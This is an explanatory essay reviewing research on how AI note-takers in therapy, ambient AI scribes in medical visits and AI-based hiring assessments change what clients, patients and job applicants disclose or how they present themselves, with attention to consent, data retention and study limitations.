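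Quinn began to feel sick only after she left the office, and she cancelled her next appointment. The therapist offered to stop using the tool, but Quinn no longer trusted her. By January, Quinn had found a new therapist and told them she did not want AI in her sessions.

This is one client's account, and NPR does not give the therapist's. It is also mainly a story about consent, and a tape recorder switched on after Quinn had asked for time might have angered her just as much. But it suggests that session transcripts can miss harm. Anyone coding Quinn's would have found a short pause followed by a client talking as usual, and might have concluded that the AI had done no harm, because the damage showed only in her leaving. Briggie and colleagues did track whether clients stayed, and found no link between discomfort and staying, but their clinic had asked people for their views before anything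 was running.

### Therapists on what changes in the room

Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist in New York, told NPR that clients know or feel that something else is listening, and that this can subtly change what they reveal. Kym Tolson, who has practiced for thirty years, says her AI note-taker has cut her paperwork from 15 or 20 minutes per client to about two, which leaves her more time to focus on clients. She also consults for Berries, the company that makes the note-taker. But clinicians with no such tie report a similar benefit. In *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, therapists who record sessions with AI say they can concentrate because they no longer have to remember every detail.

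Cohen and Tolson could both be right about the same session, because Tolson's point is about the therapist's attention and Cohen's is about the client's caution. A therapist who has stopped typing may ask better questions and hear more, while the client leaves out one or two things because the software is on. The net effect could be positive or negative, and therapists can't easily judge it because they don't hear what clients leave out.

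In *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health*, a clinician who treats people with eating disorders had feared that patients would hold back around an AI scribe, but she found that it was no barrier. However, she had been selective at first about whom she asked, and presumably began with the patients she thought would mind least. Another clinician in the study would probably not use the scribe with patients who have delusions about listening devices. Sessions recorded by AI note-takers will therefore tend to leave out the most suspicious clients, who were also the least comfortable with being taped in the clinic that Briggie and colleagues studied.

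Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) come closer to a comparison in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*. Eight psychiatrists from a hospital in Dubai each interviewed trained actors twice, first while typing notes and then with an AI scribe. The actors played patients with conditions such as schizophrenia and depression. Both the psychiatrists and the actors preferred the consultations with the scribe. One actor played a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who picked at their clothes. The actor said a psychiatrist using the scribe noticed this at once, while one who was typing took much longer.

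The AI consultations always came second, so the psychiatrists had already practiced and may have known the scenarios. The actors also had no secrets of their own to protect. Their reports are reasonable evidence that a doctor who isn't typing looks at the patient more, but weak evidence of how candid real patients would be. One actor, speaking as a patient with schizophrenia, thought such a patient might well refuse the AI.

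Only two of the eight psychiatrists asked the patient's permission to record. Some may have skipped this step because everyone knew the consultation was a simulation. Still, asking is a short and obvious part of a consultation, and the other six left it out while researchers were studying how they used the scribe.

The scribe also changed what the psychiatrists said. One began describing the patient's movements aloud ("I can see that you're fidgeting") so that the software would record them. A real patient who hears this may well become more guarded, although he may also take it as a sign that the doctor is paying attention. Another psychiatrist found there was time to ask about past trauma, which hurried interviews often leave out. If this happens in ordinary practice, clients could reveal more because they are asked more, even if the AI doesn't make them more willing to talk.

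### Clients who imagine an AI in the session

Clients are warier than therapists. For *I Don't Trust AI* (2026), Bates, Antor and colleagues asked open-ended written questions of fourteen students at a Midwestern university who had been in counseling within the past five years. Most accepted AI for scheduling and other office work, but note-taking was borderline. One student who fully supported using AI for invoices was cautious about notes because of privacy, and another worried that things she told her counselor would not "stay within the room." One would leave any counselor who used AI in or around her sessions.

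The researchers asked the students about AI in counseling generally, not whether they had been in a session with a note-taker. Like the people in Ford's study who only imagined the cameras, the students are probably overestimating the effect, at least that of the device. Their answers are a better guide to who would agree to a note-taker. Later surveys of satisfied users will not include clients who quit over the software.

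Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* reports a survey in which 201 adults significantly preferred therapy without AI assistance. The survey covered AI that helps with the dialogue itself, which is more intrusive than drafting notes afterwards, so it cannot establish how people feel about note-takers.

### The missing comparison

No published study has compared what clients reveal with an AI note-taker on and off. McCrudden and colleagues measured how often therapists used the tool, how they rated the notes and how many sessions they completed. Another research team compared 47 adults in therapy with an AI platform that transcribes and summarizes sessions against usual treatment, to see whether clinical outcomes improved.

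The closest thing to a large comparison also measured symptoms, using a standard depression questionnaire that about 14,000 clients on one mental health platform filled in repeatedly during treatment. Scores fell at almost exactly the same rate for clients in AI-assisted therapy as for other clients, and anxiety followed the same pattern. This makes a large harm to treatment less likely. But the tool was not randomly assigned, and symptom scores also depend on clients' candor. Clients could also improve while avoiding a topic, as some presumably always have.

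Researchers cannot code self-disclosure in a session that was not recorded, so they could run an ordinary recorder in every session, with the client's consent, and turn on the AI note-taker in a random half, telling the client each time whether it was on. Any difference in self-disclosure would then come from adding the AI to a recording, an effect that tape studies cannot measure. This design would not show whether clients were more guarded in both kinds of session than in an unrecorded one.

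### From tape to AI

Until someone runs such a study, the best reassurance about AI note-takers is an analogy with tape recorders. Clients get used to a tape recorder within a few sessions, so they should also get used to an AI note-taker, which is a recorder that also writes notes. The argument is fairly good as far as the device is concerned, because software on a tablet gives clients less to look at than a machine with a microphone and is likely to fade from attention at least as fast. Quinn noticed her therapist's AI note-taker because the therapist had stopped writing.

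Clients may be careful about a recording for reasons other than noticing the device. Brown's therapists thought that clients spoke to whoever might hear the tape. Clients may also care how long the record will exist and what a person or machine will conclude from it. An AI note-taker differs from a tape in each of these respects, though not always for the worse.

A trainee's tape goes to a supervisor or an examiner, and the therapist can usually tell the client which. With an AI note-taker, who can hear or read the session depends on the company's terms. Tal Salman, who helps run the note-taker Berries, told NPR that the company deletes audio immediately, keeps transcripts on servers that comply with the American health privacy law HIPAA, and does not train its AI on them. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that SimplePractice, which sells software for running a practice, lets therapists choose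 whether it may keep de-identified transcripts to improve its AI features. Jacobin's *Your Therapist's Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* (2025) describes companies whose terms allow therapy records to be sold and used to train other AI.

Even when consent is careful, clients may give it in two places. McCrudden and colleagues explain that Talkspace clients consent to the note-taker, but agree to the use of their de-identified data for research and product development when they accept the privacy policy on opening an account. Two clients who both hear "I use an AI to help with my notes" may therefore be sharing information with very different audiences. This difference matters to patients. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* cites research in which patients were willing to share anonymized data for research but worried about it reaching insurers or technology companies.

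A supervisor who reviews a recording hears the client, but with many AI note-takers, the only person who ever sees the transcript may be the therapist, who was already in the room. Clients who mainly fear being judged, as many in the survey by Levy and colleagues did, could find software easier to ignore than a supervisor. But clients who fear a leak have more reason to be careful than they did before AI note-takers. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told NPR that systems that fully comply with HIPAA still suffer major breaches.

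**How long the record lasts.** Tapes can last for decades. One of the four therapies in *Being right vs. getting it right* took place in the 1980s, and researchers were still publishing excerpts in 2023. AI recordings may be kept for much less time. In *Understanding Assisted Provider Documentation*, Spring Health, a mental health company, promises clients that it deletes the audio as soon as it has been sent for transcription and that therapists can see the raw transcript for only 72 hours.

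The AI-drafted note remains after the company deletes the audio, and it draws on everything the client said. Counselors who wrote their own reports, like those Covner studied, left out most of the talk, and clients benefited from the omissions whether or not they knew about them. Cohen worries that an unnoticed error in an AI-drafted note could come up in a client's court case. A client who hears only that the company deletes the audio may not think about the note.

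Clients may also doubt that their data is really deleted. In one focus group, a therapist who liked the idea of keeping no data remarked that she could still find deleted voicemails on her phone. One of the psychiatrists in Dubai worried instead that a glitch would erase a session for which there were no other notes. Bokhari and colleagues recognize this as a reason to keep recordings longer.

Unlike a tape recorder, an AI note-taker has to judge how to select and reword what the client said. The people who play a tape also draw conclusions, but an examiner marking a trainee's session is mostly judging the trainee. In Dubai, the AI scribe turned a patient's answer to a question about hearing voices into "denied auditory hallucinations." The psychiatrists admired the translation into clinical language, but one also found that the scribe had recorded a patient's mood as euphoric when it was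 not.

Therapists are supposed to correct such things, and Talkspace makes them change at least one thing in every note before they can submit it. Even so, the submitted notes matched the AI's drafts by an average of 93 percent on a measure of overlapping text, so most of the wording in the client's record came from the software. The drafts may have been good, since therapists nearly always rated them well. Huang and colleagues interviewed a family doctor whose patient wanted the scribe off for a sensitive matter, even after a promise to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient did not want anyone else forming an opinion of him.

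Some products go beyond notes. Jacobin describes a company that sells AI note-taking together with diagnostic assistance for 60 dollars a month. King, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Fairness Considerations in AI-Based Deception Detection Technologies*, asked 18 mental health clinicians who were also in therapy themselves to imagine a system that would go further, analyzing a client's face, voice and movements during a session and telling the therapist when the client might be deceiving her.

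Speaking as clients, 12 of the 18 said a system that exposed lies would make them uncomfortable and put a barrier between them and their therapist. Fourteen defended the client's right to withhold or distort things until ready to talk about them. They saw gradual self-disclosure as part of how therapy works, so they thought exposing a lie early would interrupt the treatment even if the system were right. Several feared false alarms or a court demanding the data. One clinician saw a use for the system in deciding whether to hospitalize a patient who might be stockpiling medication.

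The system was hypothetical, so these are again predictions, and clinicians know more than most clients about what a record can do. But habituation is unlikely to remove this kind of objection. A client can stop noticing a microphone because nothing happens when she talks near it, but a lie detector would give her a new reason to be careful each time it raised an alarm.

The focus groups were held on Microsoft Teams, which recorded and automatically transcribed them. One participant said, "I know that I have lied in therapy," and explained that it was usually a form of protection. She was talking to researchers who had promised to remove her name from the transcript, and no one was scoring her honesty. Automatic transcription did not stop her from admitting this, but all 18 participants had volunteered and agreed to be recorded, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how many others it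 would have stopped.

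## Medical visits with an AI scribe listening

A patient at a walk-in clinic may have only ten or fifteen minutes with the doctor and first hear about the AI scribe as the visit begins, whereas therapy clients may have months to get used to a recorder. Clinics adopt scribes mainly to spare doctors typing, and researchers have mostly measured the time saved. There is less evidence on patients' candor, and it conflicts. In surveys, many patients say they would hold back on some subjects, but most patients leaving real visits with a scribe seem pleased with it.

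### From the recording to the signed note

*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians use an AI scribe during a visit. The clinician confirms that the patient and anyone else in the room agree to an audio recording, then taps record in a phone app linked to the patient's medical record. The phone records the whole conversation. When the clinician stops the recording, the AI drafts all or part of a note, usually in less than a minute. The draft covers topics such as the patient's account of the illness, the physical examination, and the clinician's assessment and plan.

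Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript, and most scribes also mark who is speaking. A language model then picks out what seems clinically relevant, leaving out small talk by design, and arranges it under the headings of a note. Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, argue that this makes a scribe more than a transcription tool, because it shapes what later counts as knowledge about the patient. The clinician corrects the draft before it becomes part of the record. At Stanford Health Care, patients can read the final note online, according to Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*.

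One visit can produce audio, a transcript and a note, and different parties may hold each. The clinic keeps the note, while the company that supplies the scribe processes the audio and transcript and may use them for its own purposes if the patient's consent covers that. Huang and colleagues warn that someone could request the audio or transcript in a complaint, a malpractice case or a legal inquiry, and that it is unclear whether either is part of the official record. Both may contain remarks about relatives who have not consented.

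### What patients in New York said they would hold back

Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, studied a pilot of AI scribes at NYU Langone Health, a large academic medical center in New York. They watched 18 clinicians use a scribe and interviewed them afterwards. Separately, they used a commercial research app, Dscout, to recruit 103 NYU Langone patients who said they had already been to a visit with a scribe. Each patient received $30 for a 60-minute survey about those visits and some imagined situations.

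Three quarters of the patients were comfortable with their doctor using an AI scribe, and 63.1 percent expected to behave the same if it ran during a routine physical. But 35.0 percent said they would be more likely to censor themselves when discussing mental health, 40.8 percent when discussing sexual health, and 51.5 percent when discussing illicit activity. Almost 78 percent wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks.

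Some patients thought about who besides their doctor might see their information. One feared that "in this political climate" someone could gather women's health information and use it against her. Another didn't expect a leak but disliked the thought that the information would "permanently be on record somewhere." Many patients said that trusting their doctor was a reason to accept the scribe, but that trust does little to protect them from a court or a company.

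These percentages come from a survey, and Lawrence and colleagues did not measure what anyone said in a visit. Someone who has never used illegal drugs can say she would censor herself about them, but her record would be missing nothing. Someone who does use them may already not mention it to a doctor who types notes. The article gives no matching figures for visits without a scribe, so we can't attribute all of the 51.5 percent to the AI. The survey could also understate the problem, because its respondents were 37 on average, more than four fifths had finished college, and people who answer personal questions through an app for money are probably less private than most.

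Patients in an English fracture clinic seemed less worried, perhaps because people with broken bones have less to hide. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, analyzed 54 questionnaires handed out in the waiting room. Sixteen patients (29.6 percent) agreed that they would be less open about their concerns with an AI scribe, and 24 (44.4 percent) disagreed. They were also predicting, since they answered before seeing the doctor, and fewer than half had heard of AI scribes. Thirteen of the 54 said they would rather not be told about the scribe.

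### What a fuller notice did to consent

Lawrence and colleagues also tested two versions of the notice. After a brief description of the technology, 84 of the 103 patients (81.6 percent) agreed to the scribe. When the description added details about the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved, the number fell to 57 (55.3 percent), a net drop of about a third.

The longer notice added several facts at once, so it is unclear which of them put people off. The company's involvement is a likely reason, since 59.2 percent did not want their data shared with the vendor. One patient objected to "a for-profit AI company having access to my audio visits." Some patients may also have taken the second, longer description as a sign that they should reconsider.

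Refusals are much rarer in actual visits than in surveys. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report on more than 2.5 million uses of AI scribes at Kaiser Permanente, where fewer than 0.5 percent of patients refused after a sign or a spoken explanation. Some of the difference must come from the setting. A survey respondent can refuse without consequence, but as one of the New York doctors asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?"

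The experiment measured whether patients agreed to the tool but not how candid they were, and the two could move in opposite directions. A patient who hears only that the tool helps with notes may talk freely because she doesn't know that a company will process the recording, while one who hears the details and still agrees may be more careful. Nobody asked the New York patients whether the longer notice would have changed how much they censored themselves.

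Doctors often can't give patients a longer explanation of the AI scribe. Many of the clinicians in the New York pilot were unsure how the data was stored. One was uncomfortable after learning from the product team that data could be stored for up to a year and that the team would study transcripts to improve the technology.

### What family doctors noticed

Huang and colleagues interviewed 17 family doctors about real visits, though the doctors could only guess what patients had left out. The researchers shadowed five at work and had the other twelve demonstrate or talk through how they used a scribe. Seven doctors described patients who revealed things only on certain conditions. One doctor recalled a patient who accepted the scribe but later wanted it turned off, and said such requests usually came from people already vulnerable and stressed.

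A patient who asks the doctor to switch off the scribe keeps something out of the record but still tells the doctor. It is harder for a doctor to deal with a patient who wants the scribe off but doesn't say so. No patients took part in the interviews, so the seven accounts are mostly about people whose discomfort was visible. The doctors had chosen to use scribes, and 14 of the 17 were at least somewhat satisfied with them, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

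Fifteen of the doctors said that introducing the scribe was a burden. One at a rural walk-in clinic spent two to five minutes of a ten-to-fifteen-minute visit explaining it to new patients. Patients with sexual or mental health concerns asked about data storage, which this doctor didn't feel able to explain fully. Another doctor usually doesn't "bring it up" in sensitive first appointments. Huang and colleagues treat such appointments as visits without a scribe, not as secret recordings.

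Clinicians in New York also relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients would dislike the scribe, and avoided using it with them. As with AI note-takers in therapy, this keeps the wariest patients out of later surveys and makes scribes look more acceptable than they are. Patients who seem relaxed but have something to hide may still be recorded.

Opinions about withholding can also come to be treated as evidence as others repeat them. One specialist in the New York study said that when you are being recorded, you are "going to be more careful about what you say," and called this the Hawthorne effect. Ursin and Salloch quote the remark to support their point that automated documentation can alter how patients and doctors communicate. The expectation is reasonable, but it is one doctor's view, and the older Hawthorne research supports it only weakly.

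### Doctors who speak for the software

Changes in the doctors' speech are better documented, because doctors are aware of them and the researchers saw some of them. An AI scribe works only from sound, so a doctor who wants a finding in the note has to say it aloud. Several doctors in the Toronto study narrated physical examinations as they went. One thought patients probably preferred this to a doctor who wiggles their knee and says "huh." Ten of the 17 said speaking for the scribe helped patients understand their care.

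Patients have to adapt too. When a patient says "it hurts here," one doctor explains that "the microphone doesn't understand" and asks them to name the body part. Another doctor names it for them ("right there on your medial left knee") and suspects that patients find this slightly crazy. Listing absent symptoms was also awkward, since they were relevant to the note but not to the patient.

Doctors prefer not to say some things aloud. One felt a lump while examining a woman and told her it needed further investigation. Afterwards the doctor wrote in the note that the mass was large, fixed to the chest and concerning, and told the researchers, "I would never say that to her." She would presumably have kept this from the patient without a scribe too. But doctors who use a scribe have to remember such thoughts until the patient leaves, when they could otherwise have typed them during the visit.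 Another doctor waits until the patient has left to tell the software to add that the patient has "very significant health anxiety."

Typing notes also helped one doctor notice forgotten questions. If the note for a patient with a fever and a runny nose looked short, the doctor would wonder, "What bucket of questions did I forget to ask?" With a scribe, the doctor may not see the note until the visit is over. This matters for candor because patients often leave out things nobody asks about, without meaning to conceal them.

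A scribe may also make doctors guard against liability. Some New York clinicians worried that if the software wrote down every complaint, they would be responsible for any they had not addressed. Others felt more accountable because the software captured the whole visit. These concerns could make a doctor more thorough, but could also discourage them from inviting more complaints near the end of the visit.

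The observational evidence on doctors comes from video. *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* (Meeusen and Porter, 2015) describes an analysis by Pringle and Stewart-Evans of 339 filmed consultations. The doctors knew about the camera in only half of them. The two groups of visits did not differ significantly in length, or in the time spent on 26 of 27 common activities. The exception was that doctors who knew about the camera spent longer exploring the patient's problems. With 27 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such difference, so the study mainly suggests that the camera changed doctors little. This may not hold for AI scribes, which need doctors to describe physical findings aloud.

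### Eye contact and satisfaction

In visits without a scribe, the doctor's computer can also interfere with conversation. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,893 primary care patients at the University of California, Davis, before its clinics introduced scribes. In their comments, 23 percent complained that the doctor's typing made the visit impersonal or distracted. One patient reported talking more slowly, or falling silent, until the doctor had caught up. If typing makes some patients say less, a scribe could increase candor by ending it.

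Of the UC Davis patients surveyed, 48 percent expected an AI scribe to improve the visit, 33 percent were neutral and 19 percent expected it to do harm. Among the 64 respondents aged 18 to 30, 31 percent expected harm. Only a fifth of the patients invited completed the survey, and 87 percent of those who did were over 50, so the overall figures may be too favorable.

Patients report getting more attention from their clinicians when a scribe is in the room. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), 68 percent said the clinician spent more time talking to them and less time looking at the screen than in earlier visits. One clinician in that study said she could make better eye contact in conversations about domestic violence and still capture the detail she wanted. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026), 27 of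 39 patients agreed that their doctor had focused on them more. A doctor in the Toronto study said they couldn't chat with patients and type at the same time.

Comparisons of visits with and without a scribe find smaller benefits. *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience* (2026) covers 8,120 patients surveyed after outpatient visits at Emory University's clinics. Patients whose clinician used a scribe had slightly higher odds of being satisfied with the time they got (odds ratio 1.13). There was no detectable difference in the other five areas, which included the clinician's communication and attention. Even if the scribe had no effect, six unrelated questions would produce at least one result this strong nearly one time in five.

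In a network of emergency departments, 82.0 percent of patients gave clinicians the top score for listening when the clinicians used AI documentation, compared with 76.6 percent when they did not, according to *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026). Patients whose clinicians used it were no more likely to recommend the department. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) reports no change in satisfaction scores at a single medical group.

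Together, these results make it unlikely that scribes generally spoil visits, but they are much weaker evidence about whether patients withhold information. If one patient in twenty left out something important because of the scribe but was otherwise content, the average satisfaction score would not change, however many patients the researchers surveyed.

The Stanford survey has the same limit. Of 2,202 patients who had a visit with a scribe, 70.1 percent found it helpful and 73.6 percent wanted the doctor to use it again, while 18.9 percent did not. Shah and colleagues did not ask about privacy, trust or communication with the clinician, or why some patients opposed using the scribe again. About 60 percent of respondents were 70 or older, and only 33 were under 30.

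### Filmed patients, and where they filled in the questionnaire

Before AI scribes, researchers asked patients directly whether being recorded made them withhold information. British family doctors have long filmed consultations for teaching and for reviewing their own work. Meeusen and Porter cite a 1982 survey by I. K. Campbell in which more than 95 percent of filmed patients said they had not felt uneasy and had withheld nothing for fear of the camera. They also cite *Videotaping of general practice consultations* (Campbell, Sullivan and Murray, 1995), which found that 90 percent of patients agreed to filming and that satisfaction did not drop.

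Martin and Martin (1984), in *The reactions of patients to a video camera in the consulting room*, suspected that the 1982 result was too favorable. Campbell's patients had filled in the questionnaire at the doctor's office, where people may give the answer they think the doctor would like. In a family practice in Bedford, the Martins gave some filmed patients a questionnaire as they left the consulting room and mailed it to others six to eight weeks later. Nine percent of those who answered at the practice said the camera had made them less willing to talk about embarrassing matters, compared with 22 percent of those who answered at home.

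Nearly everyone returned the questionnaire at the practice, but only 57 percent returned it by mail, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to reply. If none of the patients who didn't reply had held back, the true figure for the mailed group would be about 13 percent, not far above the practice group's 9 percent. So the setting may explain less of the gap than it seems to. Still, both groups reported more reluctance than Campbell's did. Reluctance also differed by doctor, with 9 percent of one doctor's patients reporting it and 44 percent of another's.

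These figures also leave out the 86 of 637 patients who refused filming. Refusal was more common among patients with intimate problems. Six of the ten with breast problems refused, as did about a third of those with anxiety or depression. Of the 28 refusers who returned a questionnaire, 61 percent said they would agree to filming for a different problem. Many therefore did not want a particular problem recorded but would have accepted filming otherwise, and a study that films only consenting patients leaves out those conversations.

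The way the practice asked had a large effect on how many patients refused to be filmed. Two of the doctors used a written form for the first half of their filming and asked in person for the second. With the form, 28 of 187 patients (15 percent) refused, compared with 8 of 243 (3 percent) when the doctor asked in person. The doctors told patients that only medical people would see the film, a narrower audience than many practices using AI scribes can promise.

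Meeusen and Porter surveyed neurosurgery patients who chose to have their visits filmed and received the video to watch at home. Of those who watched it, 69 percent also showed it to a family member. No patient commented that the camera had kept them from being open, but the survey's 15 questions didn't cover this, and patients who feared the camera could have declined to be filmed.

Recording can also encourage patients to speak up. Meeusen and Porter cite work by Ford, Fallowfield and colleagues (1995), in which more cancer patients asked for clarification when they knew the consultation was being taped. A patient who will take the tape home has a reason to get the explanation right, but most AI scribes give the patient at most a note.

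### Comparing what patients said with what they had to say

Another weakness of asking patients whether they felt comfortable is that the question often comes from the people who recorded them. Spens, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients*, recorded older patients in New York during visits from nurses, therapists and social workers. They told patients they wanted to develop a computer program that detects memory problems from speech, so the notice covered assessment by a machine as well as recording. Patients said they were comfortable, and several had forgotten the recorder, but they were answering questions from the assistant who had visited them at home, on a phone call that she also recorded.

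Some of the clinicians in that project thought patients might be less willing to raise sensitive topics while being recorded, though most saw no real effect on communication. Some noticed changes in themselves, such as slowing down or paying more attention to detail. Of the 246 patients the researchers tried to reach, only 60 completed the first assessment. All but one of the eligible patients among them then agreed to recorded visits, and the one who declined was uncomfortable sharing personal details.

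A better test starts with something researchers already know about the patient. Henry, Jerant and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of threats to research validity introduced by audio recording clinic visits*, could do this because they reused data from a California depression trial. All 867 patients had filled in a standard questionnaire on depressive symptoms before seeing the doctor. Afterwards, they reported whether the visit had touched on six such symptoms, including suicidal thoughts. Researchers had audio-recorded 39 percent of the visits, with the consent of both patient and clinician.

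Patients in recorded visits reported discussing more symptoms, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other differences between patients and visits. Recording had no significant effect on whether depression came up as a diagnosis, whether the doctor recommended treatment, or how long the visit lasted. Its effect was no different for patients with more severe symptoms, who had the most to leave out. This is the best evidence that ordinary recording does not stop patients from discussing a sensitive subject, and it counts against the prediction by 35 percent in New York that they would censor themselves on mental health.

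The trial does not settle whether AI scribes change what patients reveal. The recordings were for a research team rather than a technology company, and patients carried the recorder into the visit themselves. Many had also seen trial material that encouraged them to talk about depression, which could have offset any reluctance. Patients reported only whether a symptom had come up, so "I've been sleeping badly" would count the same as a full account of why.

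Recording was not randomly assigned either, and 31 percent of the patients asked had refused it. White patients had about twice the odds of agreeing, other things being equal. In another 74 visits, the patient and the clinician had both agreed but no recording took place, mostly, it seems, because staff made a mistake or the equipment failed. Comparing these visits with the recorded ones would separate the effect of the recorder from the effect of being someone who agrees to be recorded, except where the battery died partway through and the patient still thought the recorder was running.

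## Job applicants told that an AI will assess them

Job applicants want to make a good impression, whereas patients with an AI scribe in the room may want to hide something. Many employers now use AI to screen and score applicants, and laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City require notice of it. An applicant who reads such a notice knows that AI will do some or all of the judging, but she usually has to guess what criteria it uses.

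Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, argue that people tend to think AI is good at logic and poor at emotion, and so infer that an AI assessor will reward analytical people. Applicants told that an AI will assess them therefore present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than applicants told that a human will. The researchers tested this in 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In most of the studies, all participants were told they would be assessed, and only the assessor differed.

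### People who were really looking for work

Equalture, a company that assesses job applicants with games, surveyed 1,421 applicants for the researchers. The company hadn't told them whether a human or an algorithm assessed them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), their average answer was 4.69, which leans toward an algorithm. Applicants who suspected an algorithm more strongly also tended to report adapting their behavior more, though the correlation was weak (0.12).

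The link is weak, accounting for between 1 and 2 percent of the variation in how much people said they adapted. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who has just tailored her play to a scoring system may be quicker to suspect that there is one. But the survey suggests that applicants guess who or what is assessing them even without notice, so an employer who doesn't mention AI may still get answers influenced by those guesses.

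On the freelancing site Upwork, the researchers advertised two event planner jobs that were identical except that one had an AI assessor and the other a human. Applicants had to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor by choosing a number from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 148 applicants for the AI-assessed job averaged 4.41, and the 130 applicants for the human-assessed job averaged 4.02 (d = 0.25).

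The Upwork study could not be fully randomized, so batches of invitations alternated between the two jobs. Of the 1,861 freelancers invited, only 354 applied. Freelancers who don't mind being judged by a machine may be more analytical to begin with, which would produce the same gap even if nobody changed their answers. The confidence interval for the effect size (d) runs from 0.01 to 0.49, so the true difference could be close to zero.

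### Imagined applications

In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and were randomly assigned to read that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. The researchers kept the task vague so that it would not hint at the right approach. Participants rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" from 1 to 7. On the analytical statements, those told of an AI averaged 6.00 and those told of a person averaged 5.59 (d = 0.44). On the intuitive statements, the averages were 4.20 and 4.82, respectively (d = −0.43).

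Participants also rated how much they thought their assessor prioritized analytical qualities over intuitive ones. The average was 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the person (d = 1.23), so people hold the belief that AI favors analytical qualities much more strongly than they act on it. A mediation analysis estimated how much of the effect on participants' answers passed through this belief. Naming an AI as the assessor raised the belief by 1.61 points, and each extra point of belief was associated with a 0.18-point higher rating on the analytical statements. Multiplying the two gives about 0.3 points, which is most of the 0.41-point gap between the groups.

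Random assignment supports only half of that calculation. It determined who read about an AI, but not what they believed about the assessor, and a person who sees herself as logical may assume that the assessor values logic. Studies in which researchers tried to change that belief are a better test of the explanation.

Four variations on Study 1 gave effects from 0.22 to 0.72. Study 2 repeated the test with 1,166 people who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity and imagined applying for a job. Those told that an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical, with an average score of 2.54, compared with 3.00 for those told that a person would (d = −0.30; lower scores mean more analytical). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 62 percent of people told to expect a human assessor presented themselves as less analytical than the average person told to expect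 an AI.

The researchers also looked for traits that make people react more. Only age was statistically significant, with younger people shifting more and no clear shift above about 62. But the researchers tested more than a dozen traits and circumstances, and one such result would often turn up by chance.

Study 3 added a group that nobody assessed. In the first round, people in this group described how they approach tasks and averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale. Those told that a human would assess them averaged 5.60, and those told that an AI would assess them averaged 5.85. Expecting a human assessor therefore led people to present themselves as more analytical, and expecting an AI had more than twice the effect. The researchers treat the unassessed answers as an approximation of the truth, although people may flatter themselves in an anonymous survey too.

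At least four days later, 1,138 of the participants came back and were told, again at random, that either an AI or a human would assess them. Those whose assessor changed between rounds averaged 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human (d = 0.41).

### Ranking eight qualities

In Study 4, Goergen and colleagues used a ranking task because a person can agree with every flattering statement on a rating scale. They truthfully told 1,789 online workers that the task would decide who joined a research pool. Each worker ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like themselves. The researchers told some workers that a "qualified algorithm" would assess the result and others that a "qualified person" would.

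The score is the sum of the ranks given to the four analytical attributes. It is 10 if they take the top four places, 26 if they take the bottom four and 18 if the order is balanced. The median was 18 among workers told that a person would assess them and 16 among those told that an algorithm would. A worker could lower the score by that much by twice swapping an analytical attribute with the intuitive one just above it. If we picked one worker at random from each group, the one told about the algorithm would have the more analytical ranking about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. In later studies with the same task, the figure ranged from about 54 to 59 percent.

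The effect is small, but it appeared in behavior. Participants also had something at stake, though a place in a research pool is worth much less than a job. They changed how they presented themselves without withholding anything, because every ranking contains the same eight attributes. They didn't have to lie either, because most people are somewhat analytical and somewhat intuitive and could defend several different orders.

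Many employers tell applicants that AI does the early screening but a human makes the final decision. In Study 6, with 2,330 people, the median was 19 with this notice, compared with 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a human alone. Adding a human reduced the shift but didn't remove it, presumably because applicants still had to pass the AI screening to reach the human.

### Who gets the job

Study 3 also suggests how these shifts might affect hiring. If an employer accepted everyone who scored above 6 on the analytical scale, 27 percent of participants would get the job with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Other cutoffs gave similar patterns.

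The 27 percent is probably too high an estimate of the AI notice's effect. People's answers vary from week to week even when nothing has changed, and a cutoff of 6 is close to the average answer, so a small change can move someone across it. A fairer estimate would subtract the people who cross the cutoff when the assessor stays the same. Employers also rarely hire on a single self-rating.

Still, the exercise shows how an assessment can lose validity, or stop measuring what the employer wants to know, without anyone lying. If every applicant added half a point, the top ten would stay the same, but people shift by different amounts. Suppose one applicant would normally rate herself 6 and another 5. The second is sure that AI rewards logic and gives himself a 7, while the first has no belief about what AI rewards and stays at 6. He gets the job, but his score reflects his belief about the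 assessor as much as how he works. If the job needs intuition, as event planning may, the employer has also rewarded him for hiding it.

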